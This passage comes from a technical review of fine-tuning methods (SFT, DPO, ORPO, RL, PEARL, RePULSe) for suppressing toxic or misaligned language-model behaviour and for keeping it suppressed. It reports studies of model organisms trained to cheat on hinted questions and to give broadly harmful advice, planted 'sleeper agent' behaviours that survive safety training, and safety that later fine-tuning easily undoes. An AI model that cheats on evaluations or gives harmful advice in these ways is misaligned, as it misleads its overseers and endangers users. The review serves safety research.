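Lowering only the bad joke's probability also slightly lowers the good joke's, because it makes the style they share less likely. The freed probability goes to the links, which nobody asked for. When training raises the good joke and lowers the bad one equally, as DPO does in its first step, the two effects on the style weight cancel out, and only the weight on the feature that distinguishes the jokes changes.

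ORPO, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, keeps the SFT loss and adds a weaker penalty:

ORPO loss = SFT loss − λ × log σ( log [ odds(preferred) / odds(rejected) ] )

The odds of an answer are P/(1 − P), where P is an average probability per token. λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the joke example, a λ of about 0.3 is just enough to cancel the bad joke's rise. Hong and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models.

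AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Phi-2 won 71.8% of these comparisons after ORPO, 48.4% after SFT, and 50.6% after SFT and DPO. The benchmark measures general quality, so it provides little evidence about slurs or threats. The baselines may also have been weak, since the SFT and DPO versions of Llama-2 in the same study produced output that the researchers couldn't evaluate.

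### Two routes to the same target

Training on good answers and penalising bad ones can have the same goal. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) starts from a target that keeps a reference model's good answers and removes its bad ones, much like the target Khalifa and colleagues used for hard constraints. SFT on the good answers trains a model towards this target. More generally, the target weights each answer by P(good | answer), the probability that the answer is good.

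But P(good | answer) also equals 1 − P(bad | answer), and substituting this splits the objective into two parts. One lowers the probability of bad answers, and the other keeps the model close to the reference by minimising KL(reference ‖ model). In the joke example, if the links count as acceptable, both routes give probabilities of 0.375 for the good joke, 0.625 for the links and zero for the slur.

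A penalty makes better use of a limited number of samples than filtering followed by SFT. Suppose the assistant uses a slur in one reply out of 10,000, and the company samples 10,000 replies. A filter removes about one of them. The remaining replies are almost identical to what the model already writes, so SFT on them changes the model very little. A penalty acts directly on the bad reply.

However, Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that learning from bad answers requires the KL term, which keeps the rest of the model's behaviour close to that of the reference model, while learning from good answers works without it. Minimising this form of KL divergence is the same as applying the SFT loss to answers sampled from the reference model, so their method of learning from bad answers still involves imitation.

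### When bad examples are worth having

Tajwar and colleagues similarly argue that, with complete data and unlimited computing power, the main methods for fine-tuning on preferences would all produce the same model. They compared these methods under more realistic limits, using simple choice problems, artificial language tasks and two public preference datasets.

They found that SFT on a fixed set of preferred answers can work well, without an explicit penalty or fresh samples, if the starting model already gives the best answers a high probability. If the best answers are unlikely under the starting model, training on its own new samples generally helps. An explicit penalty helps too when the preference data are also far from what the model would write, and using both methods helps more than using either alone. In these harder cases, SFT on preferred answers moved too little probability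 from poor answers to good ones.

For the games company, this suggests that ordinary chat and deliberate provocation may need different treatment. The assistant probably answers most players politely already, and more polite examples should make that more reliable. If it nearly always answers a certain taunt with abuse before fine-tuning, the company has more reason to collect and penalise the abusive replies. However, Tajwar and colleagues measured rewards and didn't count rare failures.

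In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised in 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues asked at what point in training a penalty starts to matter. They first trained a model to the end and recorded its answers to prompts held out from training. They then returned to earlier checkpoints and split each update into a part that raises the probability of good answers and a part that lowers the probability of bad ones. For each part they calculated

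score = ∇ loss on the final answers · ∇ that part of the training loss

A positive score means this part of the update moves the model towards the answers it will eventually give. The score is approximate, but it closely matched the actual effect of single updates.

| Training | Part that raises good answers | Part that lowers bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only, to make a model forget certain facts | None | Towards the final answers |
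| DPO, prompts like those in training | Towards | No clear effect |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset, early | Towards | Away |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset, late | Away | Towards |
| RL (PPO and GRPO) | Towards | Away |

On unfamiliar prompts, the penalty in DPO begins to shape what the model writes only later in training. It is also useful earlier, since the final model won fewer comparisons when Wang and colleagues removed the penalty from early training. Removing the positive part late in training was also harmful. They interpret these results as each part restraining the other. In RL, where the penalty worked against the final answers throughout training, they suggest that it keeps the model trying alternatives.

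They used these results to change DPO so that the weight shifts gradually from good answers to bad ones. This version scored higher than standard DPO on every model they tested, averaged over three training runs. All the DPO models had already gone through SFT, so the experiments don't show that a penalty could replace it. The DPO comparisons measured how helpful the answers were, and a penalty might have different effects when the aim is to remove threats or slurs.

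### Lower average toxicity without a penalty

SFT can reduce bad behaviour on average despite the missing penalty. In an early demonstration at OpenAI, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) used a method called PALMS ("Process for Adapting Language Models to Society") to fine-tune GPT-3 models of several sizes on only 80 carefully written texts that answered questions on sensitive subjects. The outputs received lower toxicity scores than those of the original models, and people rated them as closer to the intended values. The effect was stronger in larger models.

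PALMS also included control models, which Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned on neutral material. The main models did better than these controls too, so the improvement came at least partly from the content of the examples, not just from practice at writing tidy answers.

Solaiman and Dennison also examined which words the models used most often about different social groups. Bias needs a separate check because a toxicity classifier would not flag a polite text that makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man. Conversely, a model that insulted all groups equally would be toxic but not biased between groups. The SFT model that described workers with both "agentic" and "communal" words learned to follow a rule about stereotypes in one type of sentence. This is weaker evidence of reduced bias than a drop in bias across many kinds of text would be.

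The students trained on ChatGPT's conversations also became less toxic, again without a penalty. In both PALMS and these students, SFT lowered toxicity because the demonstrations were less toxic than the models' earlier outputs.

The same mechanism can also increase unwanted outputs. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, on 10,000 toxic comments from online discussions. They asked it to respond to 100 other toxic comments before and after SFT. A classifier labelled 22% of its responses toxic before SFT and 38% afterwards.

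A separate experiment used DPO. The model wrote five responses to each comment, and the classifier picked the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. After training, the share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 11%.

These two results can't be used to compare SFT with DPO because the training data differed. The SFT data consisted of toxic text, while the preferred responses for DPO were the cleanest of five. Wehner and Fritz intended their SFT experiment to represent a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone. To limit toxicity, they added a term to the loss based on a small classifier that detects toxicity in the model's internal activations, but the rate still rose to 35%.

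A fair test would have applied SFT to the preferred responses from the DPO pairs, so that the remaining difference between the methods would show what the rejected responses add. If toxicity were independent between samples, all five responses to a comment would be toxic less than 0.1% of the time, so choosing the least toxic response to each comment would give almost entirely non-toxic demonstrations. But some comments probably provoke toxic responses much more often than others, so more of the demonstrations would be toxic.

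The numbers are also imprecise. With 100 prompts, each rate has a standard error of three to five percentage points, and the researchers ran each version only once. The fall from 23% to 11% is probably real, but the difference between 38% and 35% could easily be due to chance.

### What an average leaves out

A large drop in the rate of bad outputs can still leave many of them. If SFT reduces slurs from one reply in 100 to one in 10,000, it has removed 99% of them, but an assistant that writes ten million replies will still produce about 1,000 that contain slurs.

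An average toxicity score can be even less informative, because common mild problems outweigh rare severe ones. Suppose 10% of replies are slightly rude and score 0.3, one reply in 10,000 contains a slur and scores 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.0301. If training makes half of the rude replies polite but removes none of the slurs, which the company set out to eliminate, the average still falls by about half, to 0.0151.

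Small tests easily miss outputs this rare. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million replies without a slur. It would also have to include prompts meant to provoke slurs, since even three million calm conversations would reveal little about what a determined player can elicit.

These limits apply to tests of any training method. Attacks that search for bad outputs can help when the probabilities are too hard to calculate directly.

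### Why rare outputs survive reinforcement learning

RL can penalise the unwanted outputs that remain after SFT, but only when the model samples them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that as a model improves, it produces fewer bad outputs, so training has fewer chances to reduce their probability.

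A simple case shows how strong this effect is. Suppose there are only two possible outputs with separate scores. The bad one has probability p and earns a reward of 0, and the good one earns 1. A step of size η then lowers the bad output's log-probability by these amounts:

- SFT on the good output: 2p(1 − p)η
- RL, averaged over the outputs it might sample: 2p(1 − p)²η
- A penalty applied to the bad output itself: 2(1 − p)²η

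| Probability of the bad output | SFT | RL | Direct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18η | 0.16η | 1.62η |
| 0.001 | 0.002η | 0.002η | 2.00η |
| 0.00001 | 0.00002η | 0.00002η | 2.00η |

SFT and RL slow down at almost the same rate, with each tenfold reduction in the bad output's probability taking about ten times as many steps as the one before. A direct penalty does not weaken as the output becomes rarer, but someone has to supply the bad output. In RL, it appears only when the model happens to sample it. With 500 samples in a batch and a probability of one in 100,000, about one batch in 200 contains a bad output.

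In a real model, a penalty on one insult can also make similar insults less likely, so the slowdown may be less severe. Zhao and colleagues tested this on DistilGPT2, a very small language model, by giving it the prompt "This man is a" and letting it write two more tokens. A toxicity classifier provided the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. Because each output was only two tokens long, the researchers could calculate the total probability of all bad outputs instead of estimating it from samples.

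Two standard RL methods, PPO and the simpler RLOO, quickly reduced this probability and then made little further progress. RLOO compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other samples.

The researchers' own method, RePULSe, continued to reduce the probability of unwanted outputs and reached a much lower level. It trains a second model to find outputs that score badly but are still fairly likely under the main model. It then trains the main model with ordinary RL while also lowering the probability of those outputs, using the SFT gradient with its sign reversed.

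All the methods achieved nearly the same average reward, estimated from 500 samples, so they would have seemed equally good to anyone who looked only at the average. The experiment didn't include an SFT model, so it doesn't show whether SFT or RL leaves more bad outputs. It does show that rare bad outputs can persist after RL as well as after imitation.

### Larger models and longer answers

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with SmolLM-135M-Instruct, which wrote up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which wrote up to 100. They trained on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to elicit harmful answers. A separate model scored the answers. For SmolLM, most scores lay between −5 and 5, and an answer below −5 counted as bad. For Llama, most scores lay between about −10 and 10, and the threshold was −7.

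This time training also penalised the model for drifting from the original. With that penalty, even perfect RL would only make low-scoring answers less likely, and any answer the original model could write would keep some probability. At the setting used for Llama, the probability of an answer relative to one that scores ten points higher would fall by a factor of e^(10/2), or about 150. Pushing low-scoring answers below these probabilities would worsen the combined objective of reward and closeness to the original model.

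RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between that objective and the rate of bad answers, most clearly where the rate was low. It did so with half as many updates to the main model, because every method had the same total number of samples and RePULSe uses half of them for its second model. A version that searched for bad answers among the main model's own samples performed worse, which supports the explanation that sampling is the bottleneck.

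They also attacked the trained models with a program that searches for a string of ten tokens to add to a harmful prompt. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 answers fell below the threshold. This test is sensitive to rare outputs, since an answer with a probability of one in 1,000 would appear at least once 63% of the time. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate, although the researchers used only ten prompts.

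The scoring model that defined bad answers had also supplied the reward during training, so people might judge the remaining answers differently. The researchers set the thresholds low to avoid counting answers that were merely nonsensical, so they missed some harmful ones. With SmolLM, they also compared the methods on the worst 0.01% of each trained model's 50,000 answers. This is only about five answers per model, though they averaged the measure over ten training runs.

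RePULSe's advantage also depended on training for long enough. With a weaker penalty for drift, the models took longer to settle, and RePULSe after two passes over the prompts was far behind ordinary RL after four. Zhao and colleagues expect the search for bad outputs to become harder when a model rarely produces them at the start, since the second model would then find little to learn from. RePULSe also trains that second model to write harmful text, so a developer would have to keep it secure.

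## Tests of whether removed behaviour stays removed

Suppose the games company's assistant now produces slurs rarely enough to be released. A month later, the company fine-tunes the same model on dialogue for a new game. The dialogue contains no slurs, but training on it changes the weights that kept them rare.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared how well removal by SFT and by RL holds up under further training. They built two model organisms, removed the bad behaviour from each with several methods, and trained the repaired models further. One test used 6,000 harmless solutions to mathematics and programming problems for this training. A harsher test used the data that had originally taught the bad behaviour.

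### Two model organisms

One model organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. He et al. trained it on 2,000 questions, 80% of which included a planted hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had given (E) as the answer. The training answers to the hinted questions mention the hint partway through the reasoning and end with the wrong option.

To measure cheating, the researchers asked 200 new questions with and without a hint. The exploit rate is the share of a model's correct answers without the hint that changed to the planted option when the hint was added. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had an exploit rate of 26.1% before it was trained to follow hints and 70.3% afterwards.

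The other organism misbehaves more broadly. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) had shown that a model trained to write insecure code can also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Using the same 6,000 coding examples, He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B. When a user wrote that they were bored, for instance, the model suggested expired medications. A judge model scored 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. Training on the code raised the misalignment rate from about 1.5% to 29.5%.

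SFT's chances of working differ between the two organisms. A developer who knows about the hints can write demonstrations of the right way to respond to them. Nobody knows which prompts will set off the broad misbehaviour, so for that the developer has to rely on general examples of good answers.

### Cheating that came back

To remove the cheating, SFT used 1,000 new questions with hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. RL used the same questions, with a reward of +1 for the right option and −1 for the planted one. These are the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three training runs:

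| Method | Right after removal | After 6,000 harmless examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| RL (GRPO) | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL, a version of RL proposed by He and colleagues | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

SFT and plain RL did not differ measurably at any stage, either in how well they removed the cheating or in how long the removal lasted, even though RL penalised the planted answer directly, which SFT cannot do. Both also brought the exploit rate well below the original model's 26.1%, so they removed more than the cheating that the researchers had added.

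PEARL did better. The models got about 57% of the 200 questions right without a hint, so its early lead, the gap between 5.9% and 2.0%, is only four or five questions per run. Its lead after 2,000 cheating examples is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

Whether the old behaviour "returned" is less clear, because the harsher test trains a model to cheat, and a model that had never cheated would also learn to do so. For the hints, He and colleagues report no comparison with such a model, so the rise to 35.5% could be old behaviour resurfacing, new learning or some of each.

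Another test checked whether the repaired models still reasoned towards the planted option and had only learned to change the final answer. On 30 questions with hints, a judge model read the reasoning without the final answer. In the cheating model, 33% of the correct answers followed reasoning that had been heading for the planted option. After every removal method, this share was 7% or less. That suggests SFT changed the reasoning too, but the cheating model rarely answered such questions correctly, so its 33% probably comes from only a few answers.

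### A smaller model on which SFT lasted best

The results were quite different for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Method | Exploit rate | Correct without a hint | Correct with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the cheating model) | 71.9% | 46.8% | 9.7% |
| SFT | 3.9% | 47.4% | 45.6% |
| RL | 74.8% | 25.1% | 1.3% |
| One pass of SFT, then RL | 1.3% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| PEARL | 1.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% |
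| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 39.5% | 0.7% |

Plain RL failed completely because, as in the card game, the model gave too few right answers to reinforce until some SFT had made them more common.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the SFT loss on cheating answers to make them less likely, and is combined with ordinary SFT on questions without hints. The resulting model had the lowest exploit rate in the table, but it got almost every question with a hint wrong because it had stopped choosing the planted option without learning to choose the right one. On GPT-OSS-20B, the exploit rate was still 44.7% after gradient ascent. SFT's lack of a penalty for bad answers is a limitation, but a penalty can't replace examples of what to do instead.

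After 500 further cheating examples, the SFT and PEARL versions of Qwen3-4B both had exploit rates of about 7.5%. After 2,000, the SFT version cheated much less than the PEARL version. He et al. attribute this to SFT's demonstrations, which deal directly with the hints. This can't be the full explanation, because the same kind of demonstrations did not prevent the rise to 35.5% on GPT-OSS-20B.

Ordinary SFT on the 6,000 harmless, unrelated mathematics and programming examples removed most of the cheating from the model that RL had failed to repair. Its exploit rate dropped from 74.8% to 5.2%, and its accuracy without hints doubled to 50.8%. The SFT and PEARL versions ended with exploit rates of 4.5% and 4.0%. Since even the unrepaired model ended near 5%, these similar final rates are weak evidence of how durable each repair was.

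### Broad misalignment after more insecure code

To remove the broad misalignment from GPT-OSS-20B, He and colleagues used 500 general questions, such as requests for advice on money or relationships, with safe and helpful answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. They then trained the repaired models on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code, which is three passes over the original 6,000. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over three runs:

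| Model | Before more insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no earlier training on insecure code | 1.45% | 13.31% | 19.11% | 26.52% |
| Repaired with SFT | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 14.82% |
| Repaired with one pass of SFT, then RL | 3.15% | 4.30% | 5.52% | 6.28% |
| Repaired with one pass of SFT, then PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.42% | 1.67% |

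This time the repair made with RL lasted much longer than the one made with SFT. The two worked about equally well at first, but the rate of the unwanted behaviour later rose by 11 points after the SFT repair and by only 3 after the RL repair.

The first row is the control that the hint experiment lacked. A model that had never been misaligned reached 26.52% after the same insecure code, well above the 14.82% of the model repaired with SFT. He and colleagues call the SFT repair fragile, which is true in comparison with RL, but it still made the model considerably more resistant to insecure code than it would have been with no safety examples.

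The 6.28% result includes a short round of SFT before RL. RL did even better in separate runs without SFT, where the rate started at 0.25% and ended at 3.22%. Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 24 lowered the final rate to 1.50%. Starting with SFT made RL work on the cheating Qwen model, but it seems to have made RL less effective here, where RL could already find plenty of good answers without it.

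The judge may have made RL look somewhat better than it was. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for RL and also decided which answers were misaligned, so RL trained on the test's own measure. He and colleagues therefore had three other models judge the answers:

| Judge | SFT, before → after 18,000 examples | SFT then RL, before → after 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.25% → 13.28% | 1.38% → 6.50% |
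| Qwen3-30B | 3.75% → 17.12% | 0.50% → 13.25% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 12.05% → 13.28% | 2.88% → 9.52% |

Adding RL gave better results than SFT alone with every judge, but the size of the advantage varied. By Nemotron's scores, SFT had removed less of the misbehaviour to begin with, and hardly any more appeared afterwards. On 48 further questions scored by the original judge, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 4.7% to 10.4% in the model trained with SFT alone and from 3.1% to 5.9% in the model trained with SFT and RL.

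SFT also did well in two other tests. Training the SFT-repaired model on the harmless reasoning examples reduced its misalignment from 3.62% to 0.88%. So the mathematics training that made Ren and colleagues' models more willing to help with harmful requests doesn't bring back every kind of bad behaviour. On Qwen3-8B, where the insecure code had a weaker effect, plain RL and a variant of SFT both kept misalignment near or below 2% throughout training on 30,000 examples of insecure code.

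RL does not guarantee lasting removal either. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) reported in *Sleeper Agents* that behaviours they planted in models survived both SFT and RL.

### Practice at recovering from a bad start

PEARL applies the idea, from Ross and colleagues' research on imitation learning, that a learner should practise in the situations its own mistakes lead to. Once RL has made bad answers rare, nearly all rollouts start and continue well, so the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad start.

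He and colleagues create that practice artificially. They collect bad answers from the organism and cut them off at random points. For each prompt, the model being repaired writes one group of answers from the beginning and further groups that continue these fragments. PEARL rewards only the text the model adds, and compares each continuation only with others that start from the same fragment.

With 24 rollouts per prompt and no SFT beforehand, PEARL ended at 0.12% misalignment after 18,000 insecure examples, compared with 1.50% for plain RL with the same number of rollouts. Extra rollouts therefore don't explain all of PEARL's advantage.

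The researchers also tested whether SFT could teach recovery. Each demonstration began with a fragment of a bad answer, followed by a fixed sentence that turned away from it and then a good answer. The SFT loss covered only the new part. On broad misalignment, this worked better than ordinary SFT at first (1.56%) but ended at 12.54%, not far below ordinary SFT's 14.82%. For the hints, the final exploit rate was 35.4%, the same as after ordinary SFT.

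Showing the model bad beginnings is therefore not enough to produce PEARL's durability. PEARL's results may last longer because the model writes its own continuations and gets a score for each. SFT may also have been held back by its demonstrations, which all used the same sentence to change course. Demonstrations that recover in many natural ways would be a fairer test of SFT.

### Toxicity after harmless fine-tuning

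Most developers who fine-tune a chat model don't intend to bring back its bad behaviour. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested how such ordinary fine-tuning affects toxicity. They trained six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft for one pass on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 2,400 text openings and questions, many of them chosen to provoke toxic text, and used a classifier to label the outputs for toxicity.

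| Model | Base model | Developer's chat version | After training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models. The largest increase was in Gemma-2B, from about 26 toxic outputs to about 211. All this training used LoRA, so changing a small set of added weights was enough to raise toxicity.

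Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training or picked up new habits from Dolly. If they had forgotten their safety training, each should return to its base model's rate. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B came close to that, but Gemma-2B ended well above its base model and Llama-2-7B well below. If they had picked up new habits from Dolly, they should all end at a similar rate. This explanation fits slightly better, because they ended within a fairly narrow range, from 5.8% to 8.8%. But the base models' rates were also fairly similar, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

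Toxicity changed less predictably in models that other people had fine-tuned and shared online. A customer-support version of Gemma-2B had a toxicity rate of 2.4%, up from 1.1%. On the prompts most likely to provoke toxic text, a Chinese version of Llama-3.1-8B was more toxic than the original (10.2%, compared with 7.2%) and a German version was less toxic (5.7%).

Developers of such chat models usually combine SFT with preference optimisation or RL. These experiments therefore show that later SFT can undo earlier safety training, but they do not show that toxicity returns sooner when SFT removed it than when another method did.

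### Variation between training runs

Hawkins and colleagues trained each model only once, so their statistical analysis, which supports all five increases, accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured the variation between runs in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on Alpaca, another harmless instruction set, and repeated each training run five times with different random seeds. They then gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

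Fine-tuning raised this share substantially for both models and both datasets, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. After four passes over Dolly, two Llama runs that differed only in their random seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, a gap of about 40 requests. Part of this gap comes from randomness in generating the answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave varying scores. A researcher who trains one model per method could easily mistake a gap of this size for a real difference between methods.

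A model can fulfil an unsafe request without writing toxic text. For requests involving hate speech, Fraser and colleagues also scored the toxicity of the answers. Mistral's fulfilled answers became more toxic on average after training on Dolly. Llama fulfilled more requests, but the average toxicity of those answers changed little.

Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but had Llama write the answers, then trained Llama on its own text. This damaged the model's safety far less than training on the original answers, and one pass over the Dolly questions with Llama's answers even made it slightly safer. The questions and the loss were the same in both cases, so much of the damage came from the unfamiliar answers. A developer may be able to reduce it by using demonstrations closer to what the model would write.

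Fraser and colleagues describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but the paper links to the versions released as base models. If the experiments used those versions, part of the increase may come from the models learning to follow instructions of any kind, not from a loss of safety training.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning through the company's own service. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during or after the training. Outsiders can't tell what those measures are, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of SFT itself.

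The games company should repeat its slur tests after every round of fine-tuning, even when the new data are clean. To compare two ways of training, it should run each more than once.

### Changes to the first few tokens

Safety training is easy to undo, possibly because it mainly affects how an answer begins. If training makes the first token of a 20-token abusive reply 1,000 times less likely, the whole reply becomes 1,000 times less likely, even if the probabilities of the other 19 tokens don't change. Later training then only has to raise the first token's probability to bring the reply back.

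Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the token probabilities of the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B along the same harmful answers. For each model, the KL divergence between the two versions was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

The opening words of an answer had a large effect on the rest of it. Llama's chat version began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then made the base model, which had no safety training, start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", and the share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model how a refusal usually continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the model more likely to start refusing.

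SFT and RL can both lead to this shortcut. People who write demonstrations don't begin a harmful answer and then change their minds, so SFT data has no examples of stopping partway. Once the model nearly always starts with a refusal, RL has hardly any harmful openings to penalise.

To test the explanation, Qi and colleagues changed the SFT loss so that later fine-tuning could not easily alter the first five tokens. The new loss multiplies each token's usual push by

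weight = 2σ( β × log [ P_original(token) / P_now(token) ] )

At the start the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1, as in ordinary SFT. As training makes a token more likely, the weight falls, and a larger β makes it fall faster. For the second to fifth tokens, β is 2, so a token that has become twice as likely has a weight of 0.4. From the sixth token on, β is 0.1, and the same token would have a weight of 0.97. (The first token has a β of 0.5.)

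They then fine-tuned Llama's chat version on three harmless tasks and measured how often it gave harmful answers:

| Training data | Before | After ordinary SFT | After SFT with protected first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of chats | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Protecting a few opening tokens prevented most of the damage, which is good evidence that much of this model's safety depended on how its answers began. The model still learned the tasks, though its mathematics score rose to only 37.4%, compared with 41.7% without the protection. Gemma adds little evidence, because ordinary SFT on the same tasks raised its rate of harmful answers by at most about one percentage point.

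### Whether removal has to be shallow

With different demonstrations, SFT can affect later parts of an answer. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then changes to a refusal, and mixed them with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. After SFT on this mixture, the model's probabilities differed from the base model's much further into harmful answers, and the model lost less of its safety when later fine-tuned on harmless data. Its win rate on a test of general answer quality fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

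Much of the fault therefore lies in the data. Ordinary SFT loss can teach a model to stop partway through a bad answer, but only if someone writes rather unnatural examples of it doing so. These examples offer less protection when the later data are harmful. Qi and colleagues found their model remained vulnerable in that case, and He and colleagues got little lasting benefit from similar demonstrations.

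Preference optimisation can also vary in how strongly it suppresses the later tokens of an unsafe answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Both versions penalise unsafe answers, so the penalty alone doesn't determine how strongly training suppresses the later tokens.

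After shallow removal, a model may still have the information it would need to stop later in a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful answers become easier to identify from a model's internal activations as the answer gets longer. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. Training the model to use this information when choosing its next words might therefore achieve deeper removal without having to teach it what is harmful.

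### Features that remain after training

A second explanation is that training may leave the parts of the model that produce bad text in place and only make them less active. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* by applying DPO to GPT-2 medium, a small base model.

Lee and colleagues first trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations. They then searched the model's weights for vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the classifier's vector. When active, these vectors raise the probability of swear words and insults. To confirm their role, the researchers subtracted toxic directions from the activations while the model wrote. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to between 0.245 and 0.305, depending on the direction.

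DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences reduced the score further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the toxic vectors. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations, making the toxic vectors less active on the same prompts. Lee and colleagues then confirmed that the vectors still worked by making a small change inside the model, which brought the score back up to 0.458.

Fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly, so small weight changes alone would not be remarkable. The stronger evidence is that the researchers identified particular vectors that promote toxicity, found them intact after DPO and showed that they could still have their old effect. The study covers only one small model and one kind of behaviour, and it doesn't include SFT.

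Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning on synthetic tasks in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the fine-tuned models had learned "wrappers", changes in the late layers that adapt a model's existing abilities to the new task. The old abilities also survived in Lee and colleagues' own study of DPO, but the changes were spread across the layers. They suspect the difference arises because DPO has a term that discourages drift from the reference model and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

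If that is right, SFT and DPO may hide old behaviour in different ways, but neither has been shown to erase it. DPO explicitly penalised toxic sentences and still left the toxic vectors intact, so SFT's lack of a penalty for bad answers can't explain why they survived. Training without an explicit penalty for drift doesn't guarantee durable removal either. He et al. trained this way when they used RL to remove the hint-following, and it came back as strongly as it did after SFT.

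## Experiments that change the data source or the loss

If changing only the loss or only the source of the answers removes a failure, the part that changed was one of its causes, but perhaps not the only one. Some failures have several remedies. For example, a student model that copies mistakes from its demonstrations might improve with cleaner data or with a loss that gives the mistakes less weight.

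### Less weight on unlikely tokens

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive the equivalence between SFT and RL with a reward of 1/P(demonstration). An SFT update follows ∇ log P(demonstration), the direction that raises log P(demonstration). If RL rewards only an exact copy of the demonstration, with 1, its average update is P × ∇ log P(demonstration), because the model samples that copy with probability P. Dividing by P gives the SFT update:

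SFT update = average over sampled answers of [ 1/P(answer) × reward × ∇ log P(answer) ]

A demonstrated token with a probability of 0.9 therefore gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100. Wu and colleagues argue that such weights make training unstable and cause the model to overfit unlikely demonstrations.

The weights exaggerate the difference, though. The model would sample the second token only once in 100 attempts, which cancels the factor of 100. The remaining push on a token's own score is 1 − P, which is 0.1 for the likely token and 0.99 for the unlikely one. SFT therefore pushes about ten times as hard on the unlikely token, although the ratio of the weights is 90.

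Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, multiplies each token's term by its current probability, which training treats as a fixed number:

DFT loss = − Σ P_fixed(token) × log P(token)

The push becomes P × (1 − P), which is now about nine times as large for the likely token (0.09) as for the unlikely one (0.0099).

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with each loss. These are average scores on five mathematics tests:

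| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
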